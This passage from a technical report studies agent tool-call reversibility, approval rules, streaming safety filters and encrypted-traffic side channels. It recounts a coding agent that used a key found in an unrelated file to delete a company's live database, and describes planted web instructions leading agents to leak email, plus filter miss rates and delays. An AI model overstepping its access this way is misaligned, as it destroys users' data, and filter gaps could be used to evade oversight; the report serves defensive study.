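The previous state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, whoever is acting can write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version. An agent that edits a private document and has a saved copy can meet all three conditions. If only an administrator can open the saved copy, the agent can't restore the document on its own. If the document was public for a minute and a customer read it, restoring the saved copy won't undo that.

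The same tool can fall into different classes depending on what the agent asks it to do. For example, a file editor has no effect if the agent requests only a preview. The classifier therefore starts with the class for the tool's broadest effect, lowers it only if a specific rule applies, and treats unknown calls as R4. Even simple-looking rules can misclassify a call, because a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally just reads data but can also call a function that changes something.

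The percentages make the labels look more certain than they are. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Only 75 of the 148 ratings (51%) matched the registry, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient.

Most of the disagreement is in the middle of the scale. Among tools labelled R0 or R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched (85%). Among those labelled R1, R2 or R3, only 17 of 80 matched (21%), including just one of the 31 labelled R1. The sample deliberately overrepresented these middle classes, and overall agreement would be about 74% if weighted by the registry's actual proportions. The two sets of labels aren't independent, since the reviewer is one of the paper's two authors and AI helped with both sets.

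For safety, the direction of the mistakes matters more than the average. Three of the 34 tools labelled R0 were rated R4, and an agent that trusted the registry would use them without asking.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an effect. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar automatically emails the guests, the agent can move the meeting back but can't unsend the emails. Waghmare and Sufi's specification classifies such a change by whether the agent can reverse the change itself. A reviewer who also counts the emails will put the change in a higher class.

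### Hints from the makers of tools

Many applications have only simpler labels to rely on. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker attach four hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the world outside its own system. An application might skip the approval step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one.

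A tool without hints is assumed to be able to make destructive changes, to be unsafe to repeat and to interact with outside systems. These defaults are cautious, but many tool developers leave the hints out, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A malicious server can also label a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files, so the project tells application developers not to rely on hints from servers they don't otherwise trust. It recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

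An accurate hint about whether a tool is destructive can still mislead about whether its action is reversible. According to the Model Context Protocol reference for programmers, a tool that changes things but isn't destructive makes only "additive updates". Publishing a customer's home address on a website is additive because it deletes nothing, but it may be impossible to take back.

Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own labels for 481 tools. Based on the hints, they classed read-only tools as R0 and other tools with outside contact as R4. Of the rest, they classed destructive tools as R3 and the others as R1. The hints can't express R2. The resulting classes differed from their own labels for 118 tools, or 24.5%.

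For 61 tools, the disagreement between the hints and the registry would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. Under the hints, the agent could use 20 tools without asking, though they need approval under the registry. Ten of those 20 are labeled irreversible in the registry and read-only in the hints. For the other 41 tools, the agent would have to ask under the hints but not under the registry. Given how uncertain the registry is, some of these may be errors in the registry.

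The danger of some tools depends on what else the agent can do, so neither kind of label is enough for them. A tool that searches a user's email leaks nothing on its own, but an attacker's instructions on a web page can lead the agent to search the email and send out what it finds with a messaging tool. The Model Context Protocol project therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session.

### How often would an agent have to ask?

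Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two existing test collections, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Of these runs, 949 contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the other 1,209 were harmless. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of those.

Under one of their rules, an agent that has read any data during a session must ask before using a tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones.

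| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions covered, out of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no request, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Before any change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session rule | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session rule covered 11 more attack actions than the simpler rule of asking before any change, and added only nine requests in harmless runs. All 11 came from a simulated Slack workspace and were covered only because the session rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. If it treated such visits as ordinary reading, it would cover 18 actions, the same as the simpler rule. The stricter treatment makes sense because a web address can carry a password out of a company, but 11 cases from one simulated workplace are a narrow basis for a general rule.

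The number of requests is a problem for both rules. The session rule would have interrupted about one in five calls in the harmless runs, and 85% of the runs that originally succeeded would have had at least one request. Users may start approving requests without reading them. The experiment can't show how often they would, because it used recordings and nobody answered a request. Blocking an action could also have changed what the agent did next, as Ray found with live agents.

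Saving a copy first would in principle let an agent make some changes without asking. In the recordings, though, only 15 of the 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private saved copy, and one of those was in a harmless run, so the number of requests fell by just one, from 1,904 to 1,903.

### Undoing one change without losing the next

Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files, Git (which programmers use to keep successive versions of their work) and SQLite (a widely used database program).

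| Agent's action | What a colleague did next | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Nothing | Put back the saved copy | Original file restored |
| Edited a file | Changed another paragraph | Put back the saved copy | Colleague's change lost |
| Edited a file | Changed another paragraph | Merge the versions | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
| Edited a file | Changed the same line | Merge the versions | Nothing undone, left for a person to resolve |
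| Saved a version in Git | Saved a newer version | Step back one version | Colleague's version removed from the current history, agent's still there |
| Created a database table | Added a record to it | Delete the table | Colleague's record lost |
| Changed a database record | Changed the same record | Reverse the change only if the record still matches | Nothing undone, colleague's value kept |

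After the table was deleted, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A recovery test that only compared it with its starting state would have passed.

Some undo commands did not fully restore the earlier state, even when nobody else was involved. Git's usual undo method restored the files after an ordinary commit, but undoing a commit made during a merge lost the record that the merge was under way. Deleting one kind of database table left an empty internal table behind.

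These results each come from a few artificial test files, so they show what can happen but not how often. They suggest that an action can become harder to reverse after it has taken effect. Someone who notices a bad edit within a minute can usually put back the old file. By the next day, colleagues may have built on the edit, and a safe undo procedure may have to pause until a person chooses which changes to keep.

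Recovery also depends on software the agent doesn't control, so one label for "close tab" can't cover every case. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor (one with formatting) was lost in all three.

### How many agent actions are irreversible?

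The best available measurement of real use is much lower than the registry's 21.5%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

These figures can both be right, because the registry counts each tool once, while Anthropic counted each use, and an agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that they can usually reverse. Anthropic also examined each call separately, so it couldn't assess what a series of actions did together. It couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and a call that looks reversible in the text may have consequences in a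 customer's system that Anthropic can't see.

The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible comes to roughly 8,000 in the sample, or one in every 125. If such calls were spread evenly, an agent making 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. They probably aren't, because an agent that answers customers sends many more emails than one that fixes code. Asking for approval only before irreversible calls would still cause far fewer interruptions than the session rule did in the recordings, if the software can identify those calls.

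Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had some human involvement. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupt it in about 5% of its turns. By 750 sessions, users let it act without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions and interrupt it in about 9% of turns. Interrupting works well when an agent is making a series of edits that its user can reverse, but it does little good when one call causes all of the damage.

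### A database deleted in nine seconds

A coding agent destroyed production data at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments, on April 24, 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*). According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details, and it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud company Railway.

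The agent looked for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the key for managing web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletions. With a single call, the agent deleted the company's live database, and this also appeared to delete the backups stored in the same volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed it would affect only the test environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked. A model's explanation of its action isn't reliable evidence of what caused it, but the rules did not prevent the deletion.

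The call contained a command to delete a volume and the volume's ID, but nothing that would have shown a filter that the volume held live customer data. The agent also sent the call straight to Railway's API, so hints attached to a named deletion tool would not have applied. A cautious gate could have held any deletion for Crane's approval, and Crane would have recognised the problem if the request had described what was in the volume.

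PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the database.

On April 27, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the deleted data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway employee Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. The ordinary backups had looked unavailable because the deletion had spread to them in Railway's system.

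The deletion had seemed irreversible to the people involved. Another customer had lost data that month, and a Railway employee told them in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. That would be R4 in Waghmare and Sufi's classes, but the PocketOS case fits R3 better because Railway's staff could restore the database and PocketOS couldn't. The recovery came too late for Saturday's customers, and any bookings the rental firms had entered in the meantime would have to be combined with the recovered data.

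At the time, Railway let users cancel a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it through the website, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so under the new rule PocketOS could have cancelled it before losing any data.

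## How quickly can a filter that reads along stop a reply?

A provider that streams replies has a second or less to decide whether to release a passage, because the user is waiting for the next word. Railway, by contrast, can delay a deletion for 48 hours because nobody is watching it happen. The fastest published filters flag half of the unsafe replies they catch within about five tokens of the start of the first unsafe sentence. But they miss roughly one unsafe reply in six, and far more when the provider sets them to raise fewer false alarms.

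### Three designs

A developer can make an ordinary classifier read along by having it reread the whole reply each time more text arrives. For a 320-token reply that arrives in chunks of 32, it reads 1,760 tokens in total. Filters built for streaming save the results of their earlier computation and read each token once. They differ mainly in how much of the generating model's computation they reuse.

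The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate language model that reuses none of the main model's computation. It receives the user's prompt first, and the provider can end the exchange there. After that, it receives each token as the main model generates it. Its last layer rates the text so far as safe, controversial or unsafe, instead of predicting the next word as a chatbot's would. The "controversial" label covers text that some services would allow and others wouldn't, and each provider decides how to treat it.

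A probe is a much smaller classifier that computes a risk score from the main model's internal state. This state consists of the long list of numbers that each layer produces for every token, which reflects the text up to that point. The probe takes almost no extra compute because the main model has already produced these numbers. However, the main model learned to produce them for predicting words, so they may not separate safe from unsafe text very well.

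*PGuard* (2026), from another team at Alibaba, takes states from several layers and learns how much weight to give each layer at every token. Two of its three versions also keep a running memory of the reply, because phrases that are harmless on their own can become dangerous together. On one model, the memory raised PGuard's average F1 for text replies from 0.795 to as much as 0.860. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of unsafe replies a filter catches with the share of its flags that are right.

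*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) presents a design between these two for models that run on a user's own computer. Its filter, ToRA, shares the lower half of the main model's layers. The computation then splits into two branches. One picks the next token as usual, while the other goes through the same upper layers with small trained corrections added, called an adapter, and produces a safety score. The adapter and the part that computes the score contain 2.4 million trained numbers in total, compared with about 600 million in the model itself.

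When a computer generates a single reply, the graphics chip spends most of each step fetching the model's weights from memory, which leaves computing power idle. ToRA is fast because it fetches each weight once and uses it for both branches. Zibakhsh and colleagues compared how much the three designs slow down a small model that generates 336 tokens a second without a filter.

| Design | Added time per token | Tokens per second | Added memory |
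|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard (Qwen3Guard-Stream) | 86% | 181 | About 2 GB |
| Probe (SingProbe) | 1.6% | 331 | 6 MB |
| Adapter (ToRA) | 3.5% | 325 | 9 MB |

The separate guard adds so much overhead here because it is as large as the model it checks. It would add much less to a model a hundred times its size. ToRA's advantage may also shrink on a server that generates many replies at once, since the chip then has less computing power to spare. PGuard has been tested on servers, where it reduced the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by at most 2.3%.

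### When does a score stop the reply?

Each of these filters can score a reply after every token, and the provider has to choose the threshold score that stops it. With a higher threshold, the filter raises fewer false alarms but misses more of the harmful replies.

Frequent checks give a filter more chances to be wrong. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each token, it would wrongly stop about 15% of harmless 160-token replies. Neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so the real figure would be lower, but long replies are still more likely to be wrongly stopped than short ones.

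Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply only after two suspicious tokens in a row, which screens out isolated odd scores but delays the flag by at least one token. SCM, the filter in *From Judgment to Interference*, counts suspicious tokens anywhere in the reply and stops it at the k-th. When Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for a children's service and a higher one for customer support, where needless interruptions annoy people.

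A provider can also save computing by checking less often. PGuard can score every tenth token instead of every one, which delays detection by up to nine tokens. Its developers consider this acceptable because most risks develop over phrases and passages, but a reply can reveal something as short as a door code within that delay.

### Learning from unfinished text

A classifier that works well on finished replies can do badly on unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained one only on complete replies. Its F1, averaged over harmful and harmless replies, was 92.75 out of 100 when it read finished replies and 78.60 when it judged them token by token. Judging token by token, it still caught 98% of the harmful replies, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless ones, because it treated each fragment as a complete reply. SCM, which was trained on labelled tokens, scored 97.45 on the same task.

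With a strict threshold, the same weakness causes the filter to miss unsafe replies. When Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA only on labels for finished texts, it caught 19.9% of unsafe replies during streaming at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When they added labels at 128 further points in each reply, it caught 83.5%. Its F1 on finished replies was around 81.5 in both cases, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

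To train on fragments, developers need to know where in each reply the harm begins. People often disagree about the exact token, so when the Qwen team built its test set, it asked human annotators to mark only the first unsafe sentence.

For training, the team found the token automatically. It cut each unsafe reply after every token and had several models continue the fragment. If at least 85% of the continuations became unsafe, the fragment's last token was a candidate. But some models drift into harmful text even from a harmless opening, so another model judged whether the fragment was already unsafe. The first token that met both conditions became the onset, and every token after it counted as unsafe.

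SCM's labels are cruder. Li and colleagues had a model find the harmful sentences and then labelled their nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful.

Good onset labels seem to improve a filter's speed more than the number of unsafe replies it catches. ToRA's onset labels came from Qwen3Guard-Stream. In a single training run without them, ToRA caught 85.0% of unsafe replies, slightly more than usual, but its median delay rose from 5 tokens to 25.

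### How many tokens get out first?

Zibakhsh and colleagues provide the best comparison of delays. They set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of 1,703 harmless replies, then replayed the Qwen team's 813 unsafe replies one token at a time. They repeated the test with a limit of 1%. A buffer one token longer than the median delay is long enough for half of the replies a filter catches. The last two columns are calculated from their results.

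| Filter | False-alarm limit | Unsafe replies caught | Median delay in tokens | Buffer that covers the median | Replies stopped with no unsafe token released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToRA | 5% | 83.6% | 5 | 6 | 42% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 5% | 84.7% | 7 | 8 | 42% |
| SingProbe | 5% | 71.8% | 7 | 8 | 36% |
| ToRA | 1% | 59.5% | 8.3 | 10 | 30% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 1% | 61.0% | 17 | 18 | 31% |
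| SingProbe | 1% | 48.5% | 12 | 13 | 24% |

With ToRA and a six-token buffer, r is 0 in half of the caught replies, so by the formula for harm averted, p × (1 − H(r)), the filter averts at least 0.836 × 0.5, or 42%, of the harm from a very short secret. How much more it averts depends on the delays in the slower half, which can't be worked out from the median. A longer buffer would cover more of those delays, but no buffer can raise the total above 83.6%, because the filter never flags the rest.

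The thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5% flagged 8.3% of a different set of harmless replies with ToRA and 8.6% with Qwen3Guard-Stream. A provider would therefore have to set the threshold using its own traffic and check it again when its users' habits change.

The reported delays may also be shorter than in practice, because a filter that has processed the prompt may be reacting largely to the question. It could be slower when an innocent question draws an answer that becomes harmful partway through.

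Small differences between the filters mean little. ToRA learned its onsets from Qwen3Guard-Stream, one of the filters it is compared with here. SingProbe did best on another test set, but the model that labelled that set had also labelled SingProbe's training data. The drop in detection from the 5% limit to the 1% limit is more convincing because it is 23 or 24 points for all three filters.

### Flags that come before the harm

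Other studies measure how early in a reply the filter flags it. *PGuard* flagged 86.3% of the unsafe replies it detected within the first tenth of their length and 92.3% within the first fifth. SCM caught about half of harmful replies within the first tenth and more than 80% within the first 30%.

These shares can't be compared with ToRA's delays. The number of tokens behind a share depends on the reply's length, so a tenth of a 600-token reply is 60 tokens. The shares are also measured from the start of the reply rather than from the onset, so a flag raised before anything harmful has happened looks like a success. PGuard's figures also leave out the unsafe replies it missed.

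Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 replies and found that both Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to stop the replies too early. The researchers think these filters react to single alarming words. Their own method, which monitors features inside a guard built for whole replies, stopped much closer to the marked token.

That result may not carry over to other text. When PGuard's developers tested NExT-Guard on two sets of harmless replies, it flagged 44% of them on average, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged less than 1%. The developers had to choose NExT-Guard's threshold themselves, which may explain part of the gap.

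A second check can remove many false alarms. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a filter that stops at the word "overdose" in advice on preventing one. In their system, such a flag starts a slower check that predicts how the reply will continue and reasons about whether the whole is safe. The system blocks the reply only if this check also finds it unsafe. On four collections of sensitive but harmless requests, the second check cut wrongly blocked replies from 28.7% to 7.2%. The share of attacks that succeeded rose only slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%.

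The main model keeps writing while the second check runs, and the check can take up to 1,024 tokens. The second check lowers the false-alarm rate, but unless the service holds back what the main model writes in the meantime, users can see more of a harmful reply before it is stopped.

### Holding back one sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) buffers the reply one sentence at a time. It collects tokens into a sentence, sends everything written so far to a guard model, and shows the sentence only if the guard clears it. Meanwhile, the main model writes the next sentence. The sentence that triggers a flag never reaches the user, but the user will already have received any unsafe sentence that the guard cleared earlier.

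Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flagged 80% of unsafe replies in their first sentence and 90.5% within the first two. It also flagged 7.41% of harmless replies, ranging from about 4.5% to 15.2%. Training on partial replies raised detection in the first sentence from 54% to 83% on one test set.

The buffer adds little delay at ordinary speeds. In a simulation that split replies averaging 160 tokens into 16 chunks, each check took 36 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes about 200 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. The user waits about a quarter of a second for the first words and then reads one chunk behind the model.

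At much higher speeds, checking each sentence is no longer worthwhile. Celeris-1 would write the same 160 tokens in a tenth of a second, but 16 checks in a row would take 0.58 seconds. One check of the finished reply would be faster and would be based on more text.

A buffer also lets the provider replace a flagged passage instead of ending the reply. The Qwen team tested this with a 40-token buffer. When the guard flagged something, the software discarded the held text and had the model try again, up to five times. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by another AI model. Users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, only 72.0% of replies were safe and the wait was 101 tokens.

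### The cost of Anthropic's classifiers

Most of these filters are research prototypes, but Anthropic has published the running costs of one it designed for its own service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had a language model produce training examples from it. After every token, the reply classifier estimates whether the finished reply will be harmful. (Li and colleagues group this system with filters that need the complete reply, but the Qwen team lists it among those that classify tokens.)

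In a test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the system cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing and refused another 0.38% of real traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computing. A probe on the model's internal states screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The extra computing fell to about 1%, and refusals fell to 0.05% of traffic.

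In a test of a similar arrangement on ordinary instructions, PGuard's probe flagged 0.215% of the replies, and a slower guard that reviewed those flags reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The slower guard can correct false alarms, but it never receives the unsafe replies that the probe misses.

The research limits of 5% and 1% look very loose next to Anthropic's refusal rate. If a service sends ten million harmless replies a day, a 1% false-alarm rate cuts off 100,000 of them and a 0.05% rate cuts off 5,000. The comparison is rough, since test sets contain far more sensitive questions than ordinary traffic. Still, ToRA's detection rate fell 24 points when the false-alarm limit was tightened from 5% to 1%, and would presumably fall further at 0.05%. Anthropic's figures don't include how many tokens a user receives before the classifier stops a reply.

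### Settings that developers can choose

Developers who rent a model usually choose from a few ready-made settings. The table adds Amazon's settings to those from Microsoft and OpenAI described earlier. The Amazon settings come from AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), a draft for the company's European cloud.

| Setting | Text released before the check | After a flag |
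|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default | None | The stream ends |
| Microsoft, asynchronous | All of it | A signal comes within about 1,000 characters and the stream ends |
| Amazon, synchronous (default) | None | The filter acts on the chunk before the user gets it |
| Amazon, asynchronous | All of it | The filter blocks later chunks |
| OpenAI's library of checks, blocking (default) | None | The user sees none of the reply |
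| OpenAI's library of checks, streaming | All of it | Violating text may already have appeared briefly |

All three companies make the safer setting the default. OpenAI recommends streaming for low-risk uses where speed matters, and blocking where a company has to meet strict rules. AWS promises to block later chunks as soon as its filter finds something, but sets no maximum delay.

Amazon's filter can normally mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. AWS warns that asynchronous mode does not support masking, so developers who rely on it have to accept the delay of synchronous mode.

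Even the default setting may let unchecked text through when the filter fails. According to an October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request still completes if the filter is offline or too slow, and the developer can find out only by checking the result for an error message. A developer who handles medical records may prefer to withhold the reply in that case, but must write the code to do so.

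### What happens to text that is already out?

Several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, have classifiers that can end a reply partway through. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output. The refusal arrives as a normal response with a special stop reason, so an application that checks only for errors could leave the fragment on the screen as if it were the answer.

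Developers can also have another Claude model take over after a refusal. If the reply is streaming, the second model continues from where the first stopped. A marker shows where the switch happened, and the text the user has already received stays valid. If the reply isn't streaming, the user never sees the partial text, and the second model starts over without it.

Having a second model continue the reply makes sense if the classifier stopped it by mistake, which Anthropic acknowledges can happen with harmless work in security or biology. When the classifier was right to stop the reply, the user still keeps the text already sent. The second model may be less capable, which limits what it can add. For some kinds of request, Anthropic recommends no second model, and the refusal stands.

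Some chat products delete a reply after showing it. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose watched Microsoft's Bing chatbot write a list of destructive fantasies. A message saying the chatbot didn't know enough to discuss the subject then replaced the list, but Roose had already read it and later described it in the newspaper. In January 2025, The Guardian reported that users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had seen it write an answer about free speech in China and then erase it.

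The deletions came too late to stop readers from seeing either text. Deletion would have worked better later in a long reply, when the reader is well behind the text being streamed.

### Speech

Speech gives a filter more time than text does, because a listener can't skim ahead and people speak more slowly than they read, at about 150 words a minute. OpenAI's software for voice agents checks the transcript every 100 characters by default, or roughly every 19 words. Those 19 words take more than seven seconds to say, but a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces them in half a second. The listener has heard about one word by then, and the application can discard the audio it hasn't played yet.

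The unplayed audio acts as a buffer on the listener's device. It protects only someone who listens at normal speed, because a program that records the incoming audio gets all of it at once. If the first word is the harmful one, the listener hears it before the check starts.

Some checks on speech have to run on the audio, because a transcript would not show the problem. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) describes a classifier that monitors the generated audio and blocks it if the voice stops matching the chosen preset, for instance because the model has begun to imitate the user.

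Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard only on text. They point out that harmful content in audio can build up continuously, without clear sentence boundaries, so a filter would need a different way to divide the audio.

### Which harms does a fast filter prevent?

Filters that read along work best against harm that grows with the length of the reply. At its median delay, ToRA flags a copied 600-token article after about 1% of the text has been sent.

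Filters that read along can also interrupt a dangerous procedure before a beginner has enough of it to use. The delay matters more here. In the ten-step example with 60 tokens per step, a filter that reacts after 250 tokens releases four complete steps. Those steps are almost useless to someone who needs all ten, but they are enough for a specialist who was missing only step 4.

The filter is useful for a door code or a diagnosis only with a buffer, and the measured delays may not apply to them. People could see within a sentence that the 813 test replies were unsafe, but a six-digit code looks the same whether it is a secret or an order number. A cruel remark to someone in crisis is easier to recognise and takes about a sentence, so a buffer of one sentence suits it better than one of six tokens.

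A filter that lags by a few tokens could stop most tool calls before they are complete. But these tests used chat replies, and a harmful command can look ordinary, as the one that deleted PocketOS's database did.

Nor does speed help when harm builds up over many conversations, as with the questions about an ex-partner's workplace.

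## When does streaming, or stopping the stream, do harm of its own?

A reply with harmless content can still do harm through the way a service delivers it. Someone watching a café's Wi-Fi may be able to tell from the timing of an encrypted reply, as it streams, that a customer has asked about money laundering. A filter can also do harm by blocking or cutting off a reply, for instance if its refusal confirms a secret or if it stops advice on painkillers just before stating the maximum dose.

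### What an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted text

Chatbots encrypt their replies in transit, but the usual encryption hides their content but not their length. An encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed number of bytes, so when a service sends each token separately, anyone watching the traffic can work out the token's length. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a 95-byte packet carried "Port" and the next packet, which was 93 bytes, carried "ug".

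In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) turned these lengths back into text. Many sentences fit the same lengths. A sentence missing only a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. The researchers therefore trained a language model to guess the words, which works partly because chatbots often reuse the same phrases. It accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare found that accuracy varied a lot between models and replies, and pointed out that an eavesdropper can't check which guesses are right.

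In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), two Microsoft researchers, tried only to find out whether a conversation was about one chosen topic. They took 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and timing of the encrypted messages, and tested them on versions of the question held back from training.

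They scored each classifier on a scale where 100% means it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for the same 17 models, if only about one conversation in 10,000 were on the topic, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without flagging any others by mistake.

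That projection is less certain than it sounds. For four of the models, the share of correct flags drops from 100% to 10.5% if the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm among about 2,300 test conversations would produce that drop. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in 10,000 would make no mistakes in a test of that size about four times in five, but in real use about five out of six of its flags would be wrong. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the study, also cautions that these figures are projections from limited data. But the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper who watches the same person for weeks can combine many weak signals.

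A later study suggests that the traffic of AI agents also leaks information. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and could still detect it from one agent's traffic. For ordinary chats, it told six kinds of prompt apart with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers ran open models themselves, used only ten prompts of each kind and gave the classifier the full list of possible answers, so an eavesdropper on a commercial chatbot would probably do worse.

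### Padding, batching and fake packets

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes for the Whisper Leak attack in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to fix it or never replied. OpenAI adds a random amount of meaningless text to each streamed message, which hides the length of the token. Microsoft and Mistral do much the same, as Cloudflare had done since 2024.

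McDonald and Bar Or tested three remedies on GPT-4o mini, which turned out to be harder to protect than most models.

| Remedy | Attack score without it | Attack score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | New text every 0.1 seconds instead of every 0.02, at 50 tokens a second |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

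Padding hides the size of each token but leaves the timing and number of messages visible. With padding, the attack still scored 92.9%, higher than the 91.2% it scored against Claude 3 Haiku without padding. Microsoft nonetheless considers the remaining risk on its padded service too small to matter in practice.

Batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models in the simulation, but it was less reliable in live traffic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models sent 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack still scored 99%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, which lowered the score to 83.5%, but at 50 tokens a second its users would see new text only every 1.1 seconds.

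A safety buffer doesn't necessarily hide token sizes from an eavesdropper. If a service holds back the latest six tokens but still sends them one by one, the eavesdropper sees the same sequence of sizes slightly later. Releasing a whole sentence at once, as SentGuard does, reveals only the length of each sentence.

According to OpenAI's *Get a model response*, the padding is on by default, but developers who trust their network can turn it off to save data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, found that few services pad their traffic fully and that many with some defence still leak information.

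Microsoft suggests that users worried about eavesdropping choose a service that doesn't stream. But an eavesdropper can still see the total length of a reply that arrives in one piece. Refusals tend to be short, so the eavesdropper may be able to tell that the model refused.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

The person asking can also learn from a refusal. The company assistant in effect announced that the Leeds office was closing, because Leeds was the only office it refused to discuss.

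Government agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. In the 1970s, a journalist asked the CIA for records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used in a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. Admitting to having the records would have confirmed the project, so the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" their existence. People often call this kind of answer a Glomar response (US Office of Government Information Services, 2024).

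A refusal to confirm or deny works only if an agency also gives it when it holds no information. *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, describes how prosecutors refuse to say whether they hold information about anyone's extradition until that person is arrested. If they told everyone who wasn't wanted that they held nothing, a refusal would warn anyone who was wanted.

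Suppose a share s of a company's offices will close. The assistant always refuses to discuss those, and it also refuses to discuss a share q of the others. After a refusal, the chance that the office in question is closing is

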